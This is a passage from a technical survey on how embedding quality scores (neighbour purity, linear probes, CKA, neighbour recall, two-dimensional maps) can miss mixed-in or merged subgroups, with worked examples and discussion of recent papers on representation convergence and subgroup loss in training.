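| Linear probe accuracy | How well a flat boundary separates the classes | Yes | No |
| Neighbour purity | Whether close neighbours share a label | Yes | No |
| Neighbour recall | How many close neighbours stay the same | No | Yes |
| Trustworthiness and continuity | How serious the false and lost neighbours are | No | Yes |
| Distance correlation | Whether large and small distances keep their order | No | Yes |

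A comparison of two spaces can't reveal a fault that both share. If a feature extractor has scattered a rare subgroup among another class, an exact copy of its embedding still gets a perfect score when compared with the original.

### An example with 1,000 points

Suppose two classes, A and B, have 500 points each in a two-dimensional embedding space. B forms a round cloud centred at (10, 0), and 470 of the A points form a similar cloud centred at (0, 0). Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 along each axis, so the clouds are far apart. The other 30 A points are a rare subgroup, and only their position changes.

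A classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearer centre. This rule is linear because the points equally far from both centres form a straight line. The table gives approximate scores for three arrangements of the rare points, with purity calculated for k = 10.

| Position of the 30 rare points | Accuracy | Scatter ratio | Mean silhouette | Mean purity | Purity of rare points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
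| Inside A's cloud | 100% | 12.5 | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| Scattered evenly through B's cloud | 97% | 4.6 | 0.75 | 94% | 5.5% |
| In a tight cluster at (10, 5), beside B | 97% | 4.0 | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |

In the second arrangement, the rare subgroup is mixed in. Each rare point shares B's cloud with 529 other points, of which only 29 belong to class A, so its expected purity is 29/529, or 5.5%. B's own points have an expected purity of 499/529, or 94.3%, and the main A points have 100%. The mean is

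0.47 × 100% + 0.50 × 94.3% + 0.03 × 5.5% = 94.3%.

Purity is a local score for each point, but its mean over the whole dataset gives the rare points only 3% of the weight, as overall accuracy does. The failure becomes obvious only when someone calculates purity for the rare points separately or looks at the lowest individual values.

In the third arrangement, the subgroup is isolated and its neighbour purity is perfect, but the classifier still gets all 30 points wrong because they are closer to B's centre than to A's. Neighbour purity therefore reveals the failure of the mixed-in subgroup but not that of the isolated one. With the same features, the line 3x − 4y = 15 would classify more than 99% of all the points correctly. If the subgroup were directly behind B instead, at (15, 0), no straight line could separate both parts of A from B.

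The scatter ratio falls sharply in both failures, but the value alone doesn't show why. Two clean clouds about 1.65 times as wide would also give a ratio of 4.6, with almost every point classified correctly. The ratio is slightly worse for the isolated subgroup than for the mixed-in one, even though the isolated subgroup's neighbourhoods are perfect. K-means with two clusters groups the rare points with B in both cases, so both have an NMI of 0.83 and an ARI of 0.88. The mean silhouettes are nearly equal, but the rare points' own silhouettes are negative, at about −0.81 when mixed in and −0.52 when isolated.

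Merged subgroups are harder to detect. Suppose all 500 A points are in A's cloud, with one subgroup of 250 in the left half and another in the right. Shuffling the subgroup labels among these points mixes the subgroups without changing any point's position or class label, so every score based only on positions and class labels stays the same. Purity calculated with the *subgroup* labels drops from almost 100% to about 50%, but calculating it requires having those labels.

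Merging the two subgroups can even improve a class-level score. If one subgroup's clump is centred 2 units above (0, 0) and the other's 2 units below, the scatter ratio is 6.25. Moving both clumps to (0, 0) doubles the ratio to 12.5.

### Linear separability in high dimensions

Linear probe accuracy is often the most favourable of these scores. In *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) trained six image networks further on 15 classes of everyday pictures, then embedded pictures of five kinds of flower left out of this training. In the best layers of one network, ViT, NMI was only 0.26 and mean neighbour purity was 0.36, against about 0.20 by chance. Yet a linear probe trained on 500 of the flower pictures correctly classified 90% of another 360. For another network, Swin, NMI was 0.04, mean neighbour purity was 0.24 and probe accuracy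 was 67%.

A probe can succeed where clustering fails because it uses labels to find a useful direction among hundreds or thousands. Clustering relies on distances, which also include variation along the other directions, and that variation may be unrelated to the classes. A probe's high score on held-out examples shows that the embedding contains information about the classes, but not that members of a class are close together.

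Success on the *training* examples is much weaker evidence. In two dimensions, a straight line can split any three points in any way, as long as they don't all lie on one line. In p dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for p + 1 points, unless they are specially aligned. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 dimensions, so a flat boundary can perfectly separate 2,049 typical embeddings even if a coin toss decided each label. With 4,098 embeddings labeled this way, the chance of a perfect split is still one half. If the 1,000 points in the example had 2,048 coordinates instead of two, a linear classifier could almost certainly classify all 30 rare points correctly in training, wherever the feature extractor had put them.

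Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RAPTOR* that this is a practical problem for language models. For each of six labelled text datasets and each of 28 layers, they trained a linear classifier to separate the two classes, with settings that heavily penalised training errors. The classifier made no errors on the training set in 152 of the 168 combinations (90.5%).

Gao and colleagues call this a diagnostic rather than a definitive certificate, because many of the fits did not fully converge. But any fit with no training errors does separate the points, so poor convergence would mostly make the count too low.

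Accuracy on held-out text was much lower for some of the same datasets. On the Common dataset, 24 of the 28 layers were separable, but the paper's tuned probes reached only 72% to 75% accuracy in the best layer of each of six models. On the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, 26 layers were separable and the tuned probes reached 74% to 79%.

Separable data also allow a logistic classifier's weights to grow without limit, because once the classifier has separated the training points, larger weights always lower its training loss. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on large weights and chose its strength using separate validation data. To check whether the resulting direction depended on a few examples, they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training data and refitted the probe. The directions had a typical cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.81 for probes with an untuned penalty.

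For a rare subgroup, the most informative probe score is its accuracy on *held-out* members of that subgroup.

### Distortion in two-dimensional maps

People often check an embedding by drawing it as a two-dimensional map. This is a quick way to notice clusters, but the map can't preserve all the distances among points with hundreds of coordinates.

Three methods are especially common. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the two directions in which they vary most. This tends to preserve the large-scale layout, but points that differ only in other directions land on top of each other.

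t-SNE converts distances in the full space into probabilities p, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant pairs. It does the same for distances on the map, giving probabilities q, and then moves the map points to reduce Σ p log(p/q). Distant pairs hardly affect this sum because their p is so small, so the distances between clusters on the finished map mean little. UMAP works similarly but pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes the clusters tighter.

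De Bodt and colleagues measured what these maps preserve on four datasets. In the table, "neighbours" is the share of a point's 10 nearest neighbours that remain its nearest neighbours on the map, and "distances" is the correlation between distances in the full space and on the map.

| Dataset | PCA: neighbours / distances | t-SNE: neighbours / distances | UMAP: neighbours / distances |
|---|---|---|---|
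| Mouse brain cells | 2% / 0.92 | 46% / 0.45 | 25% / 0.53 |
| Cells from lab-grown brain tissue | 2% / 0.88 | 38% / 0.67 | 21% / 0.64 |
| Human genomes | 4% / 0.83 | 20% / 0.68 | 14% / 0.46 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 0% / 0.32 | 26% / 0.27 | 8% / 0.23 |

Even the best of these maps lost more than half of each point's closest neighbours. They are therefore poor evidence about the position of individual points, but they can be useful, since a lost neighbour may still be in the same cluster.

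The distortions can resemble the failures that people look for in an embedding. In *ScaleMAP*, Poorna and Cicerone (2026) used UMAP to map Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Among pictures whose 15 nearest neighbours in the original data all shared their label, 40% had at least one neighbour on the map with a different label. Someone looking only at the map could easily mistake some of them for a mixed-in subgroup. The paper's method, which adjusts UMAP to preserve differences in density, reduced the figure only to 38%.

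A map can also hide a real cluster. In an image of worm tissue with 650 measurements per pixel, Poorna and Cicerone identified a small group of pixels that UMAP had merged into a neighbouring area. They confirmed that the group was distinct by looking for directions in the original data that separated it from the rest. This check is less convincing if the group is small, because a separating direction is easy to find in 650 dimensions.

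Different methods can also place the same data point differently. An and Tang (2025), in *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning*, compared four maps of blood cells from people with HIV. UMAP placed a single plasmablast firmly inside a cluster of monocytes, a different type of immune cell, but PCA and t-SNE did not. An and Tang propose combining several maps and keeping the patterns they share. This should remove distortions specific to one method, but not those common to all of them.

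De Bodt and colleagues recommend using two-dimensional maps to explore data and form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses separately. For a suspected subgroup, this means calculating neighbour purity or running a clustering method in the full embedding space.

### One scale from local to global

Local and global scores usually have different units and chance levels, so it is hard to say whether a map that is better on one and worse on the other has gained more than it has lost. A November 2026 proposal by Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, puts both on one scale. It starts from neighbour recall Q(k) and corrects it for chance. Among n points, a random map preserves an average of k/(n − 1) of each point's k nearest neighbours, so the corrected score is

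v(k) = ((n − 1)Q(k) − k) / (n − 1 − k).

For any k, a random map scores 0 on average and a perfect map scores 1. Han defines local fidelity, L, as the score for k = 10. Global fidelity, G, is the average score for neighbourhoods containing 30% to 50% of the data.

The corrected formula isn't new, and de Bodt and colleagues use the same one. Han adds a proof of what it measures for large neighbourhoods and a statistical test for comparing two maps. When k is half the data, v(k) depends only on how often the map and the full space agree on whether a point is in the nearer or farther half of the data, measured from another point. On a sample of 1,999 MNIST handwritten digits, PCA scored 0.328 and t-SNE scored 0.183, which correspond to agreement on 66% and 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. PCA was the better global map, but it was not very accurate.

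Han tested the common belief that t-SNE preserves local structure better and PCA preserves global structure better. Han accepted this for a dataset only if t-SNE's lead in L and PCA's lead in G were both larger than chance would explain. Neighbouring points tend to have similar scores, so Han divided the points into 20 blocks and estimated the uncertainty by leaving out one block at a time. In the local comparison, this kept the false positive rate to 2% or less, compared with up to 20% when every point was treated as independent.

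In tests on 12 datasets of 50,000 to 1.38 million points, t-SNE preserved local structure better and PCA preserved global structure better on nine, though only narrowly on three of those. On two others, PCA's global lead could have been due to chance, and on a retail dataset t-SNE was better at both scales. For one million text passages, t-SNE was more accurate for neighbourhoods of up to about 150,000 passages (95% interval 79,000 to 222,000), and PCA was more accurate for larger ones. t-SNE is therefore usually the better of the two for examining a small subgroup, but it can still be inaccurate, as on all 70,000 MNIST digits, where its L was only 0.377.

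L and G are also averages, and Han gives an example of what they can miss. Han compressed the embeddings of 8,356 passages from the annual reports of 106 companies. Searches for each company's passages missed 223 in total, or 2.7%. For PNC Financial Services, the search missed 17 of 105, or 16%. Yet PNC's L was 0.96, meaning its passages kept nearly all of their 10 nearest neighbours.

Calculating the score for one company did not reveal the problem, because 10 neighbours are far fewer than the company's 105 passages. Han therefore also calculates v(k) with k matched to the size of each company's set of passages. Across companies, this score had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the share of passages missed, compared with −0.44 for L. It is a better warning sign, but calculating it requires knowing which passages belong to which company. PNC also had only the 16th lowest score of the 106 companies.

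## How far global and local structure come apart in real embeddings

An embedding can group inputs well at a coarse level but poorly at a fine one. In trained models, the size of this gap depends heavily on how finely someone divides the data and how many neighbours they count.

### Sub-fields and research agendas

Many search tools for scientific papers embed each paper's text and return the papers closest to a query. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) tested whether those papers address the same research question or only belong to the same general area. The test needed a grouping that did not come from the papers' text, so Yoo grouped them by citations.

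Yoo sampled 500,000 papers from each of eight scientific domains and kept 3.58 million after cleaning. The average paper had only about nine direct citation links to others in the sample, and 17% had none. Yoo therefore also linked two papers if they shared at least three references, or if at least three other papers cited both. The final graph has 153 million links, most of them from shared references.

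An algorithm then divided the graph into communities by trying to maximise

Q = Σ_C (e_C − γ n_C(n_C − 1)/2),

where e_C is the total weight of the links inside community C and n_C is its number of papers. The second term is γ times the number of pairs in the community, so a community raises Q only if its average link weight per pair exceeds γ. A higher γ produces smaller, denser communities.

With γ = 0.0001, the algorithm found 73,477 communities, which Yoo calls sub-fields. Yoo ran it again with γ = 0.01 inside every sub-field of at least 200 papers. This gave 328,738 research agendas, counting each smaller sub-field as a single agenda.

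Finally, Yoo embedded the titles and abstracts of 1.6 million of these papers, 200,000 per domain, and searched for each paper's nearest neighbours within its domain. Three of the four embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding and two sizes of the open model Qwen3, are general-purpose. The fourth, SPECTER2, was trained to treat papers that cite each other as similar. The table shows where the ten nearest neighbours fell, averaged over the domains. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

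| Model | Same sub-field | Same agenda | Same sub-field, different agenda | Different sub-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 52.4% | 21.0% | 31.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 51.9% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 47.3% | 17.8% | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| SPECTER2 | 44.7% | 15.2% | 29.5% | 55.3% |

Yoo emphasises the drop from 45–52% at the sub-field level to 15–21% at the agenda level. But for every model, more neighbours came from a different sub-field than from a different agenda in the right sub-field, so much of the error is already present at the sub-field level. Neighbours from another agenda in the same sub-field resemble merged subgroups, while neighbours from another sub-field are closer to the mixed-in case.

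Making Qwen3 about 13 times larger added only 3.3 percentage points at the agenda level. Training on citations did not help either, since SPECTER2 had the lowest average at both levels. Yoo suggests that a direct citation mostly indicates a shared topic, because only a small part of a paper's reference list concerns its own agenda. However, Yoo ran SPECTER2 without an adapter, an extra set of weights that tunes a model for one kind of task, so a version adapted for search might do better.

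### Chance, agenda size and the choice of partition

Two random papers from the same domain share an agenda 0.009% to 0.046% of the time, depending on the domain. The embeddings do 490 to 2,017 times better than chance at this level, but only 23 to 198 times better at the coarser sub-field level.

Yoo answers that the ratio is large only because chance is so low, and that someone using the search still gets about eight off-agenda papers out of ten. That is a fair point about search, but it doesn't show that the embeddings lack information about agendas. Dividing Yoo's chance rates gives a probability of about 2% to 5% that two random papers from the same sub-field share an agenda. Among neighbours in the right sub-field, 34% to 41% do, so the embeddings partly separate agendas.

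An agenda may also have too few papers in the search pool for even a perfect embedding to find ten correct neighbours. Agendas with more than one paper contain 19 on average in the full graph, but the search pools hold only about 45% of the graph's papers. That leaves an average of eight or nine per agenda, including the query itself.

Large agendas contain more papers, so the average paper belongs to a larger agenda than this. Multiplying Yoo's chance rate by the 200,000 papers in a pool gives the size of the average paper's agenda:

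| Domain | Average paper's agenda, in papers | Neighbours with the same agenda (mean of four models) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 92 | 28% |
| Computer science | 56 | 26% |
| Environmental and earth sciences | 47 | 22% |
| Materials science | 36 | 18% |
| Biology | 23 | 16% |
| Chemistry | 22 | 12% |
| Engineering | 19 | 17% |
| Biomedical | 18 | 10% |

The domains fall in nearly the same order in both columns, with engineering as the main exception. Yoo attributes the differences between domains to vocabulary. Physics papers name distinctive instruments, for example, while biomedical papers use words such as "receptor" and "pathway" for many unrelated mechanisms. Vocabulary may contribute, but agenda size alone could explain much of the pattern.

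This objection applies less to the single nearest neighbour, because only one match is needed. The nearest neighbour shared the query's sub-field 61% to 68% of the time and its agenda 36% to 44% of the time. So the gap between sub-field and agenda is real, but the figures for ten neighbours probably exaggerate how badly the embeddings capture agendas.

The 15–21% figure is also ambiguous. Yoo's text describes it as a share of the ten nearest neighbours, but the formula gives the match rate at rank 10 alone, counting the query itself as rank 1. If the formula is right, the figure describes only the ninth neighbour, and the share over all the closest neighbours would be higher.

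The partition is also a choice. A higher γ would give smaller agendas and almost certainly a lower score. Yoo tried eight values of γ for the sub-fields and got similar results across a middle range, but reported no such check for the agendas.

Yoo read the neighbours of 16 papers to check whether the agendas made sense. One paper used ultraviolet spectroscopy to study Herbig Ae/Be stars, a type of young star. All ten neighbours were about these stars and in the same sub-field, but only one was in the same agenda. The others used X-rays, infrared light or other methods. These results might satisfy an astronomer who wants to learn about the stars, but would be poor for one looking for papers on the same technique. Yoo accepts that citation communities are only a proxy, and that putting each paper in a single agenda slightly overcounts errors for papers that belong to several.

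*Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap, using expert judgement instead of citations. Six experts arranged statements about Danish policy on a canvas, 20 at a time, with similar statements close together. The researchers then checked which of two statements each expert and each embedding model placed closer to a third. The models agreed with the experts 18 to 27 points less than the experts agreed with each other. Models that agreed more with the experts also tended to produce better clusters, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The panel was small, and five of the six experts worked at the same think tank, so their judgements may not reflect how other people see the issues.

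### Reranking with citations

Yoo also tested whether citations could recover the agendas that the embeddings missed. The test used 80 short descriptions of research agendas, ten per domain, each with a few representative papers. Yoo scored each search method by how often its top result shared an agenda with at least one of those papers.

The best embedding model, Gemini, scored 50.6%, and SPECTER2 scored 39.7%. BM25, a standard keyword search, scored 39.3%, so it has the problem too. Yoo then took the top 1,000 keyword results for each query and reordered them by how often other papers in the same results cited them. This raised the score to 59.6%. A version that used a language model to write the keyword queries scored 57.7%.

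Yoo presents this as a diagnostic test rather than a new search method. The result suggests that citations carry useful information that the text embeddings lack, but the comparison favours citations. Citation links defined the agendas, and Yoo drew the 80 topics from highly cited papers, which a ranking by citation count tends to put first. The nine-point lead over Gemini amounts to only about seven queries, and in computer science and physics the best embedding model beat both citation methods.

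The domain scores are also doubtful, because they can't be the simple share of queries that the paper describes. With ten queries per domain, that share would always be a multiple of 10%, but the results include values such as 21.4% and 42%.

### Whether different models converge

Researchers check embeddings against outside standards, such as citations and expert judgement, and also compare embeddings with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

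In one comparison, a vision model embedded 1,024 Wikipedia images and a language model embedded their captions. Neighbour recall measures the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces. More capable language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the agreement was low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 13.5% for one typical pair of models, compared with about 1% by chance.

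Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued in February 2026 that chance inflates some of the scores in this research. They looked especially at *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a global score. CKA starts with a table of the similarities between all pairs of inputs in each model. After centring the tables, which are K and L below, it calculates the cosine similarity between them:

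CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA can be high for two unrelated embeddings if they have many dimensions and few inputs. Random points in a high-dimensional space are all nearly perpendicular, so the two tables of pairwise similarities look alike, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so their CKA rises even without real agreement. Neighbour recall hardly has this problem, because its chance level doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

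Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Larger models have more layers, so they get more chances at a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the highest score over all pairs of layers. They did this up to 500 times and set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile of the results. The calibrated score is

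max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)),

where s is the original score. It is 0 for agreement no better than the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
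| Neighbour recall, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour recall, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration greatly weakened the trend in CKA but barely changed the trend in neighbour recall. All 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain on both kinds of score, so the calibrated results cast doubt only on whether global agreement grows with capability.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs and depends on their exact distances. Its calibrated scores were about zero. They concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are, a narrower claim they call the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

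### Which points are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that this comparison changes both the scale and the kind of relation being measured. Neighbour recall is local and depends only on which points are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either change might explain the difference between them.

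You et al. therefore wanted a global score that ignores exact distances, so they used the *minimum spanning tree*. Building one means linking the two closest points, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that is already connected, until n − 1 links join all n points. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

After calibration, this score still rose with model capability. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the models:

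weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / t).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller t is stricter. You et al. did the same for neighbour recall. With t = 0.1, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. With t = 0.01, both kept about 6% and rose less steeply with capability. They concluded that models converge on which points are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

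Some of the drop follows from the formula. A link that is 10% longer in one model has a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, but less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01. The flatter trend is better evidence, because a stricter formula alone doesn't determine which models should drop most.

The spanning tree may also capture little global structure. It always links each point to its nearest neighbour, because that is the point's shortest link. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the two trees in a typical pair of models. The global score therefore mostly repeats neighbour recall with k = 1, which probably explains why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between it and their local score.

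The remaining links connect separate groups of points, so only these links could show global agreement. Shi and colleagues found more agreement on them than chance would explain in at least 93% of pairs, but the agreement did not clearly increase with model size.

### Calibrating the highest score

In an October 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues also questioned the loss of the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers and is higher for those whose embeddings vary along many directions. When Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions and take the highest score, the resulting threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that gave the highest real score.

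Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.22. A larger model has a highest CKA of 0.36, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.25, so its calibrated score is 0.15. If the layer that scored 0.36 had a threshold of 0.10 on its own, its calibrated score would be 0.29, higher than the small model's.

Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA.

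| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or weakened sharply in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. It remained in Pythia, where the score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through or at the end of each model, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any family.

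The loss of the trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence, though it isn't evidence for it either. Two of the model families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the highest score also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. Rescaling the embeddings differently turned the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer from positive to strongly negative, for both neighbour recall and CKA.

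The results for bias-corrected CKA are also puzzling. Its chance level is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it, and in Shi and colleagues' tests calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less. Yet in Gröger and colleagues' results, a score of this kind fell from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled the model families, whereas Shi and colleagues analysed each one separately, but it isn't clear that this explains the difference. It remains an open question whether models converge globally.

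### Ten neighbours among a thousand or a million

How local a neighbourhood is depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1% of the data, which Koepke and colleagues argue is a coarse neighbourhood. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may agree on a car's nearest neighbour only because there is just one other car. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

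When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items instead of 1,024, agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Agreement within pairs of vision models and within pairs of language models was still 35% to 62% in the larger searches. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection. Among one million items, more capable language models no longer agreed more with the vision model on the ten nearest neighbours.

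Shi and colleagues replied that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from measuring at a finer scale. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main point, which Shi and colleagues' data support. Each doubling of their test set cut agreement by about a third for image–text pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by about 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Models trained on different kinds of data seem to disagree more as the scale gets finer.

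Koepke and colleagues' results on ImageNet fit this pattern less well. They compared how two models rank the distances between images, and took the agreement between vision models as the ceiling. For images within a class, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of that ceiling. For the distances between class centres, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 scored by the weakest pair of vision models. By this measure, agreement was about as good within classes as between them.

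Collection size also matters for Yoo's agendas. In a random sample of 1,024 papers from one of the eight domains, most papers would be the only one from their agenda. A sample of that size could show whether two models agree on broad topics, but could hardly show whether they agree on agendas.

### Shared neighbours can be shared errors

All of these convergence scores measure agreement between models, not whether the neighbours are right. Two networks that group birds by background may agree perfectly on neighbours while placing waterbirds pictured on land among the landbirds. Two of the pathology models that de Jong and colleagues examined could likewise agree because both respond to a laboratory's stain rather than to the cancer.

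Calibration doesn't remove agreement that comes from a shortcut both models have learned. Shuffling breaks the match between the two models' inputs, so it shows how much agreement would arise by chance. A shared shortcut produces more agreement than that, and the excess counts as real agreement in the calibrated score.

Disagreement between models isn't necessarily a fault. A vision model that groups cars by pose and a language model that groups them by make may each be right for some purpose.

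These scores are also averages. If two models shared 13.5% of neighbours on 99% of image–caption pairs but none on a subgroup that made up the other 1%, the overall score would still be about 13.4%.

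## How training separates classes while losing or misplacing subgroups

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training examples, so a subgroup with few examples barely affects the result. Class labels are the only information about which examples belong together, so learning a distinction that the labels leave out does not lower the loss.

### Rarity

The example of common and rare clouds from Sohoni and colleagues has simple enough numbers to work through. Each input has two hidden attributes, z₁ and z₂, which are either +1 or −1. The label is z₂, and the input is a point near (4z₁, z₁ + 3z₂). This gives four clouds:

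| Cloud | Label | Share of its class | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common positive | + | 1 − a | (4, 4) |
| Rare positive | + | a | (−4, 2) |
| Common negative | − | 1 − a | (−4, −4) |
| Rare negative | − | a | (4, −2) |

Each cloud's standard deviation is also a, so the clouds tighten as the rare ones shrink.

A linear classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. Its logistic loss on a point is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the result for a positive point and minus the result for a negative one. By symmetry, both classes have the same average loss, which is approximately

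(1 − a) log(1 + e^(−4w₁ − 4w₂)) + a log(1 + e^(4w₁ − 2w₂)).

As a approaches zero, the first term dominates. For weights of a fixed length, that term is smallest when w₁ = w₂, which puts the boundary on the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0. The centre of the rare positive cloud is then on the wrong side, since its coordinates sum to −4 + 2 = −2. The worst-group accuracy is of order a, so it falls to zero as the rare clouds disappear.

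*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) instead minimises the highest average loss of any subgroup, so it requires subgroup labels. Here it gives the boundary x₁ = 4x₂, which is about 2.9 units from all four centres. Its worst-group accuracy is 1 minus a term of order a, so it approaches 100% as a shrinks. The centres of the common clouds were 5.7 units from the previous boundary, so they are now closer, but the clouds are still on the correct side.

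The proof limits the length of the weights. Sohoni and colleagues describe this as a simplification, but the result depends heavily on it. If we treat each cloud as a single point and limit the length to 0.5, ordinary training misclassifies the rare clouds when a is below about 5%. With a limit of 1, the threshold is about 0.4%, and with a limit of 2 it is about 0.002%. With no limit, lengthening the weights in a direction that classifies all four clouds correctly would keep lowering the loss, so ordinary training would eventually get the rare clouds right. Rarity therefore causes these errors in combination with something that keeps the weights small, such as a penalty on large weights or a short training run.

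### Spurious correlation

The failure in this example depends on where the rare clouds are as well as how rare they are. The horizontal coordinate matches the label in the common clouds and contradicts it in the rare ones, as the background does in Waterbirds. The rare positive cloud is 6 units from the common negatives but more than 8 from the common positives. If it were at (4, 2), the diagonal boundary would classify it correctly however rare it was.

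Real datasets show a similar contrast. Sohoni and colleagues trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 after removing 95% of the 8s, so that 8s made up only 1.2% of their class. Accuracy on the worst digit was still 93.9%. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land make up about 5% of their class, yet worst-group accuracy was 63.3%. The tasks differ in other ways, but a rare subgroup seems much more likely to be misclassified when it shares a strong cue with another class.

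A network can learn a cue such as the background early, after which training gives it little push to learn a better one. The size of the logistic loss's gradient is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin, so an example with a margin of 4 has only about 2% as much effect on the scores as a badly misclassified one. Once a network has learned the background, the common pictures in Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird, barely push it to learn about the bird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the other class's usual background, and a large network can memorise those individually. The embedding of a new waterbird on land may then mostly reflect the land, which places it among the landbirds as part of a mixed-in subgroup. If the network has also learned something about the bird, the subgroup may be isolated instead.

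*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied how an easy feature can displace a useful one. They used *contrastive learning*, which trains a feature extractor to place some pairs of inputs close together and others far apart. Without labels, each close pair is two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops.

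Xue and colleagues added random bits to the images as an extra channel. The bits carry no information about the class, but they make it easy to recognise two versions of the same image. On a version of CIFAR-10, a very narrow network, which has a small embedding, reached 86.7% class accuracy and 34.4% subclass accuracy. A network 32 times as wide reached 97.7% and 76.7%. The small embedding lowered class accuracy by 11 points and subclass accuracy by 42, so checking only class accuracy would have missed most of the loss.

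Their analysis of a linear model gives a possible reason. When the embedding has too few dimensions for every feature, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between examples. A larger embedding solves this, but it doesn't help when the irrelevant feature takes many values and the image alterations leave it intact, as with a coloured background that stays the same in both versions.

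### Hard cases and wrong labels

Some subgroups look so much like another class that no classifier could do well on them. Sohoni and colleagues define a task's *inherent hardness* as the lowest worst-group error that any model could achieve. Giving a subgroup more weight in training can't reduce the worst-group error below that limit.

Their skin lesion experiment may be an example. An ordinarily trained model had an AUC of 0.957 overall, but only 0.875 when the benign lesions were limited to those that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. These made up 23% of the benign training images, so they weren't especially rare. Training with group DRO and true subgroup labels left that AUC at 0.875 and lowered the overall AUC to 0.933. On CelebA, by contrast, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 89.3%, while overall accuracy fell by about three points. The skin lesion result can't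 prove that the limit is inherent, since a different feature extractor or higher-resolution images might still separate the lesions.

If most images in a subgroup have the wrong label, giving them more weight trains the model to repeat the mistake more reliably. Random labelling mistakes also interfere with methods that look for subgroups with high loss, because mislabelled examples have high loss too. When Sohoni and colleagues corrupted random labels, their clustering-based method still beat ordinary training, but only while each class had fewer corrupted labels than its smallest subgroup had members. They didn't try this on Waterbirds, where waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the data, so even a low error rate would produce more mislabelled images than there are waterbirds on land.

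### Class collapse

Merged subgroups can appear even when every subgroup is common, easy and correctly labelled. If a network continues training after it has classified every training example correctly, the embeddings of each class often shrink towards a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 as part of *neural collapse*. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews its four properties:

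- The embeddings of each class concentrate around the class centre.
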